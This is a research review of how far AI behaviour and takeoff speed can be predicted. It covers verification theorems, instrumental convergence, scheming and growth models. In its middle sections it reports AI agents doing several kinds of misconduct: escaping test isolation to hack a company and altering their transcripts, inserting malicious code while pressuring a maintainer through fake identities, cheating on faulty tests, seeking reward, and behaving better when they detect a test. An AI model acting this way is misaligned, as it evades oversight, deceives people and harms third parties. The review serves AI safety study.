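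A checker can avoid the limits set by the theorems if it is allowed to reject some safe programs. Suppose the rule is that a program must never open a vault. A checker that rejects every program containing an instruction to open the vault will never admit a violator, though it will also reject harmless programs that contain the instruction but never reach it. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves that no set of mechanically checkable rules can admit every safe program and no unsafe one, but that restricted lists like this can be perfectly reliable. The eBPF verifier, which checks small programs before they run inside an operating system's core, works on the same principle.

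Several other authors draw a similar lesson. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that any fixed verifier will fail to certify some compliant cases once they are complex enough, and recommends supplying a proof for each case. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, want developers to build the guarantee of alignment into a system's design instead of inspecting an arbitrary finished model. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, points out that Rice's theorem does not cover facts about how a program works, such as its number of internal states, and that some of these are easy to decide.

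Hard cases seem to be rare among ordinary programs. When Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, fairly short test runs caught almost every violation of the safe rule. But for any checker that took shortcuts, Pérez-Acle could also write a program that defeated it. A superintelligence trying to get past its checker would resemble those purpose-built programs more than the random ones.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, makes the best case that the theorems matter in practice. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that people may be able to verify one fixed system at one moment, but argues that an AI that improves itself keeps becoming a different program, and that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a safety property will survive the next change. If so, a safety certificate can remain valid automatically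 only for a system whose behavior has stopped changing.

This result is directly relevant to an intelligence explosion, in which the system that matters is many changes removed from the one people tested. But it concerns the set of all possible changes, and developers could restrict which ones they allow. They could keep a fixed checker outside the system and reject any change that comes without a proof the checker can verify. The system would miss some good improvements and might fall behind a rival with no such rule, but it could still improve. Gumbau Mezquita regards such restrictions as sacrifices of generality, though the theorem does not measure how much generality would be lost.

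The practical obstacles are more serious than the logical ones. A real computer has finitely many states, so someone could in principle check them all, but even 300 bits of memory have about 10⁹⁰ possible states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Modern AI systems contain billions of learned numbers that nobody chose to make checking easy, and nobody has a precise definition of harm for a checker to apply. CSER agrees that unintended consequences of complex programs could be a great source of risk.

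Alfonseca and colleagues' practical conclusion is milder than their title, *Superintelligence cannot be contained*. They say that, at best, people will face an error rate that is arbitrarily small but never zero. In the 2016 preprint, they note that people already run billions of programs without proof that none of them will set off a nuclear war. They doubt that this confidence would carry over to superintelligence, but say that computability theory cannot settle the matter.

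### Predicting the winner without the moves

Vingean uncertainty means being unsure what a smarter agent will do while being fairly sure it will reach its goal. This can look like a contradiction. In a game, for example, the result depends entirely on the moves, so it seems that anyone who can't predict the moves shouldn't be able to predict the result.

Chess ratings show how large the gap can be. Under the Elo system, a player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score of

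1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. With a gap of 800 points this comes to 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Now suppose a spectator can guess each of the stronger player's moves with 55% accuracy, a figure chosen only for illustration, and that the guesses succeed or fail independently. The chance of guessing all 40 moves of a game is 0.55⁴⁰, or about 4 in 100 billion. The spectator can be almost certain who will win and almost certain to get the sequence of moves wrong.

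Yudkowsky explained in 2008 why uncertainty about a smarter player's moves differs from randomness. Suppose a weak chess player estimates, for every position, how likely Kasparov is to make each move. A computer then picks its moves at random using those probabilities. At every turn the weak player is as unsure of the computer's move as of Kasparov's, yet he should expect to beat the computer and lose to Kasparov. A move that looks absurd to him is probably a blunder if the computer makes it, but if it is Kasparov's, he has probably missed the reason for it.

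In *Belief in Intelligence*, another essay from 2008, Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can predict that you will reach the airport even though you can't predict any of the turns. That prediction depends on knowing that your friend wants you to catch your flight and is competent enough to get you there. If the driver were a kidnapper, the turns would be just as hard to predict, and you would be wrong about the destination.

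The comparison between chess and superintelligence is weak here because we know that Kasparov and Stockfish are trying to win, and we know from their past games how good they are. Smarter AIs may be more likely to reach "whatever destination they were steering toward", in the words of *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, but if we don't know the destination, we can't tell whether anyone will be harmed along the way.

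Greater intelligence also helps only where there is room for skill. Even the cleverest opponent cannot beat a careful player at noughts and crosses, because correct play guarantees at least a draw. People who expect a superintelligence to win any conflict with humanity think the real world is much more like chess. They have some reason to, since the world offers far more options than a chessboard and people understand only some of them.

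### What almost any goal would require

Instrumental convergence is the claim that intelligent agents with very different goals would seek many of the same means, such as resources and continued operation. If the claim is right, someone could predict some of an agent's behavior without knowing its goal. A system with the goal of curing cancer and one with the goal of calculating as many digits of pi as possible would both need electricity and computers, and neither could pursue its goal if someone switched it off.

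If the claim is right, people can predict something important about a system without knowing its goal. An article that Yampolskiy quotes gives the example of finding a giant alien machine. We might recognise its metal pipes and superconducting cables as ways of moving material and energy, and infer that somebody had designed it well, without knowing what it was for. Although his paper is about unpredictability, Yampolskiy goes further and says that every sufficiently intelligent agent will adopt these instrumental goals. Anyone who accepts this must also accept that some things about a superintelligence are predictable.

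Seeking useful means, such as resources, leads to dangerous behaviour only if the system has goals about long-run results in the world and taking resources from people serves those goals better than trading with them or doing without. An AI whose only goal was to translate one letter would have little reason to take over a power station. It might do so to make its success slightly more certain, but only if it placed no value on anything the takeover would damage.

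Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, disputes the prediction itself, arguing that evolution gave living things a drive to survive and that we should not assume a system people design would have one. He imagines an AI that solves a sliding-block puzzle and scores 100 points minus one for each step. The best possible score in his example is 98. If the AI could rewrite its own scoring rule, it could give itself an infinite score without moving a block. Menezes expects any designed superintelligence to eventually discover this option and then do nothing.

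A system whose only goal was a high score might take the option, but one whose goal was to solve the puzzle would have no reason to, because changing the score leaves the blocks where they are. Menezes also gives little reassurance about the period that matters in a takeoff, since he accepts that the usual risks apply to systems that are smarter than people but can't yet defeat the protections on their scoring rules. On his account, stronger protections make that dangerous period longer.

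### Counting the possible goals

Instrumental convergence makes it very important which goals developers produce, and some people try to predict those goals by counting the possible ones. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the best-known version of this argument in his report *Scheming AIs* (2023). He defines a schemer as an AI that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. An AI that performs well because it wants what its trainers want must have a fairly specific goal, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since performing well would help it achieve any of them. If there are many more ways to be a schemer, perhaps training is more likely to produce one.

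Carlsmith preferred what he called a hazy version of this argument to a calculation. In that version, the number of routes to scheming is a reason to take it seriously unless someone explains why training would avoid it. He put the chance of scheming at about 25% for sufficiently advanced, goal-directed systems trained by the usual methods. Belrose and Pope were replying to this kind of argument when they made the comparison with networks that memorise their examples.

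A made-up example shows how much depends on training. Suppose an AI could end up with any of a million goals, of which 1,000 are safe. If all the goals are equally likely, the chance of a safe one is 0.1%. If training makes each safe goal ten times as likely as each unsafe one, the chance rises to about 1%. If it makes each safe goal 10,000 times as likely, the chance rises to about 91%. The number of safe and unsafe goals is the same in all three cases, so knowing it isn't enough to choose between these answers. Treating the goals as equally likely also raises the earlier problem of how to divide up the possibilities.

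Defenders of the counting argument can reply that training has no obvious way to favour safe goals over a schemer's, because it rewards behaviour, and a competent schemer behaves as well as an honest system during training. This is a good objection to the view that rewarding good behaviour is enough. But training seldom produces networks that merely memorise, even though such networks can also score perfectly on the training examples, so it must favour some solutions over others with equal scores.

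It is less clear which goals this preference favours. Scheming takes extra reasoning, which might put schemers at a disadvantage if training rewards efficiency. But "do whatever gets high marks" and "do what the user wants" are both simple patterns that work across many tasks. Belrose and Pope's objection shows that a count alone cannot establish that disaster is probable, but it does not show that training produces safe goals. Researchers have to study trained systems to find that out.

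### Answers to the opaque wall

People were already arguing in the 1990s about how much can be predicted beyond the arrival of superintelligence. In 1998 Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, and published the 13 responses in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Hanson objected to Vinge's comparison between people trying to understand a superintelligence and goldfish trying to understand people. He thought goldfish fail because they can't think abstractly at all, whereas people can reason about minds quite unlike their own.

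Bostrom thought people could predict a good deal about a superintelligence. Yampolskiy quotes him as expecting it to spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If there were several competing agents, Bostrom expected economics to explain some of their behaviour. He also suggested a way to make much more detailed forecasts. People will create the first superintelligence and can influence its values, and it will then be powerful enough to make the world fit those values. A forecaster could therefore list the values its creators might plausibly have and expect the world to end up arranged in whatever way best satisfies one of them.

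This prediction is like the one about Kasparov, but on the largest possible scale, and it also depends on knowing the goal. Bostrom wrote that a serious mistake could leave a superintelligence with values nobody intended, and he saw nothing implausible about one whose only goal was to turn the universe into park benches. If developers can't reliably give a system the goals they choose, we can't predict much about the future from the developers' values.

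The physicist Michael Nielsen argued more modestly in the same exchange that predicting the future doesn't require certainty, only judging some possibilities more likely than others. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but there were good reasons to expect it. Nielsen suggested starting with what physics rules out. Relativity, for example, gives strong grounds for thinking that no machine will send signals faster than light. Fox likewise argues that no machine, however intelligent, will break the laws of physics or compute something that Turing's idealised computer could not.

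These limits are real, but they usually rule out only a particular way of getting a result. If two people encrypt a message with a random secret key as long as the message and use the key only once, no amount of intelligence can recover the message from the encrypted text alone. A superintelligence could still read the message by stealing the key or persuading one of them to reveal it. No known law of physics rules out every way a hostile superintelligence could harm people.

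A more promising idea comes from research on cellular automata, simple computer models made up of a row of black or white cells. Each cell's colour at the next step depends on its current colour and those of its neighbours. Some of these models seem to be computationally irreducible, which means that there is no faster way to find out what they will do than to run them step by step. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether a less detailed description might be easier to predict.

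They grouped the cells into blocks, summarised each block, and looked for a new rule that applied to the summaries alone. Such a rule works if summarising the starting row and applying the new rule gives the same result as running the original model and summarising the final row. They found rules that worked even for irreducible automata. According to *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008), an automaton called rule 110 became much simpler and more predictable this way, even though it can carry out any computation that a computer can.

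For example, suppose that at each step, a cell in a row turns black if it and both its neighbours were black, or if it was white and exactly one neighbour was black, and otherwise turns white. The resulting rows can look very irregular. If you divide the cells into blocks of three and call a block full when all three cells are black, a block will be full three steps later exactly when it and the blocks on either side of it are full now. So you can predict whether a block will be full in 300 steps by checking whether it and the hundred blocks on each side are all full now, though this won't tell you where the other black cells will be.

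So a system can be unpredictable in detail but predictable in some broader respect, though we can't choose which. Full blocks happen to follow a simple rule in this example, but many other summaries of the same row would not. Nobody has found such a rule for whether an AI system will cause mass harm. Israeli and Goldenfeld's result only removes one reason to think none could exist.

### What each position needs

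Unpredictability is grounds for dismissing the risk only if we are ignorant of outcomes as well as actions, and so ignorant that no precaution looks better than any other. Nothing in the theory supports this. Yampolskiy's proof is about individual decisions, and Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs. Instrumental convergence, if it holds, gives a reason to expect conflict over resources, so even if we didn't know a system's goals, good and bad outcomes would not be equally likely.

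The claim that nobody may assume the risk is absent needs much less support. It holds if there is a credible way for harm to happen and nobody can yet show that the particular system planned will avoid it. This doesn't depend on any impossibility theorem, and good enough evidence about that system would remove the objection.

Yampolskiy's permanent ban follows from unpredictability only if every superintelligence worth building would remain unpredictable in the ways that matter for human survival. The theorems would support this only if a useful superintelligence had to be able to run any program, or turn itself into any program. Alfonseca and colleagues and Gumbau Mezquita make assumptions of this kind but do not prove them.

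Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, by contrast, depends on predicting both that a superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity and that developers using today's methods would give it goals that lead to such a conflict. The chess comparison supports only the first prediction, and only to the extent that the world rewards skill as chess does. The second depends on what training does to real systems.

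## How well people have predicted the behaviour of existing AI systems

Researchers have sometimes predicted how their AI models would behave. After a surprise, people easily believe they saw it coming, so a prediction should count only if someone made it before anyone knew the result. How specific the prediction was also matters. A teacher who says that some pupils will cheat in an exam has predicted less than one who says that a tenth of them will, and much less than one who names the pupils.

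### A result that surprised researchers

For their early 2025 paper *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's model GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model a little further on a small set of examples. All 6,000 examples showed an assistant writing code with security holes and not mentioning them. When the researchers asked the model about subjects unrelated to programming, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. On a selected set of questions, about a fifth of its answers were misaligned.

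Before one paper was published, other researchers rated how surprising they would find each item on a long list of possible results. The list included the paper's real results, which they rated as highly surprising. This is a clear failure of prediction, because the researchers did not expect the real results even when they saw them listed. But the survey didn't ask for probabilities, so we can't tell how far wrong they were.

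Later work has made the effect somewhat more predictable. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activity as it read each test question before fine-tuning. They found that these recordings could be used to predict how well aligned the model's answers would be after fine-tuning. This may help developers guess which subjects a future round of fine-tuning will affect, but the team knew to look only because the effect had already surprised researchers.

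Even scoring a prediction of this kind is difficult. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that two fine-tuned models can give misaligned answers at nearly the same overall rate but misbehave in quite different ways. Someone could therefore predict the rate correctly and still be wrong about what users would see. The measured rate also depends on which judge scores the answers and on the judge's threshold for counting an answer as misaligned.

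Good behaviour can spread in the same way. OpenAI mixed a small amount of training in traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction into a model's ordinary training. The model improved on dozens of tests, including tests of deception and harmful advice, and became harder to push into harmful behaviour. It improved even when the added training covered a single domain. Someone who expected narrow training to have only bad side effects would not have predicted that it can also improve a model broadly.

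### Two incidents during security tests

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes how a group of OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in 2026 to obtain private information. An agent is a model that carries out tasks on its own, using tools such as a web browser. OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 agents to work on cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board and got onto the internet without permission. They also tried to tamper with the transcripts of their actions.

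People had predicted something like this for decades. Vinge argued in 1993 that confinement would not hold a much faster mind, and instrumental convergence implies that an agent could find outside access useful for almost any goal. But Vinge was writing about superhuman minds, and these agents were not superhuman in general, so the failure came earlier than his argument required. OpenAI had designed the tests assuming that the agents would stay apart, so it presumably did not foresee that they would organise.

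The incident is weaker evidence for instrumental convergence than it may appear, because the agents' assigned work was already hacking when they hacked something they shouldn't have. We learn something alarming about these agents, but not much about how agents given other kinds of work would behave.

Something similar happened at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it runs such tests under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reported that agents had tried to insert malicious code into an open-source software project and had created fake online identities to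 pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code.

In an investigation published on 23 October 2026, AISI tested a natural explanation for the attacks, that the agents thought they were in a simulation. If so, telling a model that its target is real should make it attack less. AISI replayed the scenario with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The attack rate did not fall, although the same model often said that attacking would be harmful when AISI asked it about the situation separately.

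So the simulation explanation would have led to a wrong prediction of the replay, and asking the model for its opinion would have given false reassurance about how it would act. The replay doesn't establish why the model attacked, though, because the model may not have believed what AISI told it. Test writers often invent details to make a test realistic.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

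Sometimes developers know which behaviour worries them and only need to know how often it will occur. A model might behave well in a thousand tests and still do something terrible once in a million uses, which could mean many times a day for a popular product.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to get more information from those thousand tests. A model's answers vary, so even a question that receives a safe answer has some chance of receiving an unsafe one, which they call the question's elicitation probability. Measuring this probability for each question shows how close the model came to misbehaving, even if it never did.

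They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of questions. Write Q(*n*) for the elicitation probability that only one question in *n* reaches. For large *n*, they found that it roughly follows

−log Q(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−*k*)

where *C* and *k* are positive numbers that they estimate from the ten riskiest questions in the sample. As *n* grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and Q(*n*) rises towards 1.

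Suppose the riskiest question in 100 has a one in a million chance of producing dangerous instructions, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one in a thousand chance. If Q is that chance, −log Q (base 10) has fallen from 6 to 3, so it halves with each tenfold increase in the number of questions. It should be 1.5 at 10,000 questions and 0.75 at 100,000, which correspond to chances of about 3% and 18% for the riskiest question. A developer who asked each of the first 1,000 questions once would almost certainly have seen no failures.

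Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 questions, they forecast how risky the riskiest of up to 90,000 questions would be. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, but some were so far off that the average miss was a factor of about 50. A simpler statistical method missed by a factor of about 250 on average. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for Jones and colleagues' method. Underestimates matter more here because they give developers false confidence.

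They also forecast misaligned choices. They generated 100,000 sets of standing instructions like those a business might give a model, such as to act as a medical or sales assistant. The model then answered multiple-choice questions, such as whether to make a change that would temporarily shut it down. The method forecast how likely the model was to make the misaligned choice under the worst instructions, with an average error of 5 percentage points. The error rose to 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the small sample had made that choice more likely than not.

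This method has successfully predicted how often a behaviour occurs, not just what kinds of behaviour occur. But it works only if someone has already named the behaviour to look for and later users ask the same sorts of questions as the testers. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model, and that multiple-choice answers may not match what a model does in open-ended situations. In the AISI replay, a model's conduct did not match its stated judgement.

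### An old warning and a new experiment

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the job. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) introduces it with the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and so lost his food and his daughter. Dario Amodei and colleagues warned about reward hacking in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016. In a well-known early case, a program that was supposed to win a boat race steered in circles to collect points.

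The warning that models will exploit loopholes in their training has remained accurate as models have improved. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four training games with hidden loopholes, such as a way to tamper with the score. Models often learned to exploit them without being told to.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides a more demanding test because it includes predictions registered in advance. In its 17 experiments, 20,111 agents worked on programming problems. In each problem, one of the tests for checking the code was wrong, so a correct program would fail it. Agents were told not to tamper with the tests or tailor their code to them, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. An agent cheated if it broke these rules to pass the faulty test.

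When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When lone agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, and when team agents worked without it, only 4 of 68 did. Amodei and colleagues' warning gave reason to expect some cheating, but Vaid found out only afterwards that such a bland sentence could increase it so much.

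Vaid also made more specific predictions. Psychologists have found that people break a rule more readily when they see others break it and get away with it. Vaid therefore expected AI agents to copy a cheat most often when the system had accepted it. As predicted, 94% of agents who saw an accepted cheat by a teammate cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid also expected an honest teammate's warning to help least after the system had accepted a cheat. Among agents who saw a warning, 82% cheated if the record marked the cheat as accepted, and 20% if the record left it unmarked.

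The theory did less well on rejected cheats. If approval were the whole explanation, rejecting a cheat should have stopped other agents from copying it. But when the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, 68% of agents still copied the cheat, down from 96%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that the record also gave agents a working method, which they could copy even if the cheat had been rejected.

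It was also hard to determine whether cheating carries over to new work. In one experiment, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, though nothing in that problem's record encouraged it. Of the agents who had seen an empty record, 32% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, cheating spread on the first problem. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

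Most of these experiments used one OpenAI model, and results from one model are a poor guide to another. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But in a study by Hu and colleagues that Vaid cites, the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did, so we can't conclude that Anthropic's models are reliably more honest.

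### Predicting what training will favour

A fair count of old warnings must include some that have not come true as clearly. Ajeya Cotra in 2022 and Carlsmith in 2023, for example, warned that training could produce models that care about their score. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from this kind of reward-seeking, in which a model works out what would score highly and acts on that. A model that considers faking a test result, but decides against it because a grader would probably catch it, is seeking reward without hacking it. Such a model behaves well for as long as the grader is watching.

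It is hard to tell from a model's behaviour whether it has learned what its developers intended. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) give the example of a program that was rewarded in a game for collecting a coin, which always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The program learned to run to the right, but it seemed to have learned to find coins until someone moved the coin.

Højmark and colleagues used a similar method on OpenAI's model o3. They took versions of the model from different stages of one run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scores well. They taught each version that its grader would reward one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. The later versions were more likely to do what the grader would reward, as the warnings suggested. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat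 the experiment with an open model called Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Perhaps Olmo's training was too short or too uniform to produce it, but that explanation would come after the result, and someone would have to test it on another model before it counted as a prediction.

Some researchers want a theory that could make such predictions beforehand. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* starts from the principle that training strengthens a pattern of thinking to the extent that it leads to behaviour that training selects. This is useful, but it can't distinguish between motives that lead to the same behaviour in training, so it may not tell a reward-seeker from an honest model.

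Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, tries to quantify these pressures with a mathematical framework for working out why a trait becomes more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training will favour strategies that work everywhere, including reward-seeking. *Physics of RL*, a simpler mathematical model, had led to the same hypothesis.

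To see why this might happen, suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts at a single type of task. A trick that suits only that task can earn a reward every time, and so can the general habit of working out what the grader will reward. If the 10,000 attempts are instead spread evenly over 100 types of task, each special trick has only 100 chances to earn a reward, while the general habit still has 10,000. But the habit of doing what the user asked can also earn a reward on every type of task, so variety alone does not determine whether the model learns to seek reward or to be honest.

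Van der Weij and colleagues checked the framework against real training runs with several training methods and models, and report that it held. This supports its description of how traits change, but doesn't show that people can use it to predict a trait nobody has observed. Whether more varied training makes large models seek reward is a separate question, and the conflicting results from o3 and Olmo 3 show that the effect may exist in some models and not others.

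Predicting how capable a model will become seems easier than predicting how it will behave. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Yuchen et al. (2026) extrapolated the final values of a model's parameters from the early part of its training run. This made training up to two and a half times faster and kept more than 96% of the model's reasoning performance. A developer could learn from a forecast like this that a model will soon be much better at hacking, but not whether it will hack anyone.

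### Reading a model's internal activity

If a model's answers are a poor guide to what it will do, researchers can try to look inside it. They can record every number the model computes, which is a more complete record than psychologists can get of a person's brain activity, but it is difficult to work out what the numbers mean.

In one experiment on a small open model, Vaid found a pattern of internal activity associated with being told that cheating was allowed. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (explicit permission to cheat), agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat scored 0.49, and those that saw the same cheat without any label scored 0.35. This supports Vaid's idea that acceptance works partly like permission, although the two scores' uncertainty ranges overlap.

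Some researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models, have turned to more practical aims. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda says his team now favours safety-related tasks that researchers can test on today's models. A tool can succeed at one such task without explaining everything the model does, so its success doesn't show that it could predict the model's behaviour in general.

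A monitor that read a model's internal activity could give useful warning, but usually at short notice. It might detect that a model was planning something, but it couldn't predict what next year's model would plan. It could also fail if a much more capable model reasoned in ways that the monitor's designers had never studied.

### From present systems to superintelligence

In most of these cases, people had foreseen the kind of failure but not the circumstances. They expected models to game their scores and escape confinement, but did not foresee that one sentence about acceptance would make a rare cheat common, or that agents working separately would set up a message board. Emergent misalignment was an exception, since even the kind of failure surprised researchers.

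Knowing what kind of behaviour to expect is often enough to justify a precaution. A school that expects cheating can lock up the exam papers without knowing which pupils would look at them. At least for the next few years of development, this counts against Cowen's claim that the only honest attitude to AI is agnosticism. Knowing the kind of behaviour is less help in deciding whether a precaution will work, because that often depends on details. OpenAI had tried to keep its agents apart, and Vaid's reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, yet neither measure was enough.

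The researchers who made numerical predictions could first watch a model in hundreds of similar situations. Jones and colleagues needed a sample of the model's own answers, and Vaid planned each experiment using results from earlier ones. Researchers cannot sample a superintelligence's answers before it exists. They can sample its predecessors' answers, but that helps only if successive models fail in similar ways. The change from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 5.5 suggests that two models from the same company can behave quite differently.

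Tests are also less informative if a model can detect them. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it treats as real and in none that it identifies as tests. If it identifies nine out of ten tests, its testers will see misbehaviour in only 1% of tests. Running more tests of the same kind would make the 1% estimate more precise but no closer to 10%.

There are already signs of this problem. In the Anthropic research that Nanda discusses in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well on alignment tests but often said that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to that suspicion, the model behaved worse in some cases. In the AISI replay, newer Claude models attacked less than Mythos 5 but more often said that they were being tested. They may have become safer or better at recognising tests, and we can't tell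 from AISI's attack rates alone how much of the improvement comes from each.

None of these systems is superintelligent, and people caught them. AISI's security team noticed the data transfers, and investigators worked out what OpenAI's agents had done even though the agents had tried to alter their transcripts. A better hacker would leave fewer traces, so the known failures are probably the clumsier ones. But greater ability doesn't have to bring worse conduct. Claude Opus 5.5 clearly understood the faulty tests and reported them.

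The incidents make one part of the argument for precaution much more concrete, because it is no longer purely hypothetical that an AI would break out of a test, deceive a stranger or try to hide its tracks. But the incidents fall far short of what Yudkowsky and Soares predict. Vaid's agents broke a rule to get a piece of work accepted, which doesn't require any goal that outlasts the task. To conclude that a superintelligence would have goals that lead it to kill everyone, one also has to show that training gives models lasting goals of their own, and that these would conflict with human survival.

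## How well takeoff speed can be forecast, and how that differs from forecasting behaviour

The speed of AI progress is in one respect easier to forecast than AI behaviour, because people can fit a model to data on past progress. But in the usual model of an intelligence explosion, whether progress speeds up or fades depends on a single quantity, and current estimates of it are too uncertain to determine which would happen.

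### The growth model

The model is about software, meaning the algorithms, data and training methods that determine how much a developer gets out of a given stock of chips. Write A for the level of software and L for the amount of research labour. The model assumes that

growth rate of A = *c* × L^λ × A^(−β)

where *c* is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers improve software twice as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly good ideas get harder to find, which is one of Thorstad's reasons for expecting AI progress to slow. If a company never hired anyone new, its software would grow more and more slowly as A rose.

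Once AI systems do all the research, labour can grow without hiring. If software becomes twice as efficient, a developer can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so L rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ − β). Economists usually compare λ and β as a ratio, r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. Fully automated progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1, even though the number of AI researchers keeps growing.

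Suppose that λ is 1 and r is 1.5, so that β is two-thirds. Each time A doubles, its growth rate rises by about 26%, and the next doubling takes about 21% less time. If r is 0.8 instead, each doubling takes about 19% longer than the last. Ten doublings multiply A by about a thousand. If the first one takes six months, the model gives these results:

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
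|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 21% shorter | 3 weeks | 2.2 years |
| 1.05 | 3% shorter | 4.5 months | 4.3 years |
| 0.95 | 4% longer | 8.3 months | 5.9 years |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 2.4 years | 12.3 years |

If r stayed at 1.05, each doubling would take less time than the last, and infinitely many would fit into about 15 years, whereas if r stayed at 0.95, each doubling would take longer than the last. Governments would hardly notice the difference at first, though, because the first thousandfold improvement would take more than four years either way. For people who need time to respond, whether r is close to 1 or well above it matters more than whether it is slightly above or below 1.

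The record of past industries is good evidence that ideas get harder to find, but it doesn't rule out acceleration under full automation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines how much a 1% rise in the stock of ideas increases the discovery of new ones when the number of researchers stays the same. Acceleration would require an increase of more than 1%, and in industries from agriculture to semiconductors the increase is well below that. But in those industries, the product being improved doesn't do the research. If a 1% rise in the stock of ideas increases discovery by only 0.3% with a fixed human staff, the result changes when the researchers are themselves software. The same rise then also increases research labour by 1%, and if discovery grows in proportion to research labour, it increases by 1.3% in total.

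### What the estimates of r support

Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic as well as academics, take their estimates of r from a study of past progress in three subfields of AI, with central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9. Averaging across the subfields gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. They start from an estimate that software improvements alone double training efficiency every 4.5 months. On these figures, if AI research became fully automated and nothing else held it back, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about 17 months, and a year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

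A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Such models usually assume that λ is at most 1, since researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. Lowering λ to 1 while keeping r the same would lengthen the 17 months to about 23.

The uncertainty about r matters far more. The 90% interval runs from about 0.7 to 2.1 for one subfield, 0.4 to 2.7 for another, and 1.1 to 3.2 for the third. In two of the three, the data are compatible with progress that fades after full automation, but also with progress much faster than the central estimate. Ruling out an explosion from these numbers would therefore be as overconfident as predicting one.

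Chan and colleagues say the estimates could be wrong in either direction. The underlying study measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in each subfield, which is a crude proxy for work done inside companies. The data also come from years when developers' computing power was growing very fast. Some software improvements work well only on a large scale, so the growth in computing power may explain part of the measured progress, and r would be lower if the supply of chips stopped growing. But the estimates mostly leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, so the true value of r could be higher.

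Even a correct value of r would not be enough to forecast the speed, because other things could slow progress, the most disputed being limited computing power. Researchers test new ideas by training models, and if these experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion. Developers can already learn a good deal from very small experiments, but nobody knows whether small experiments will remain enough.

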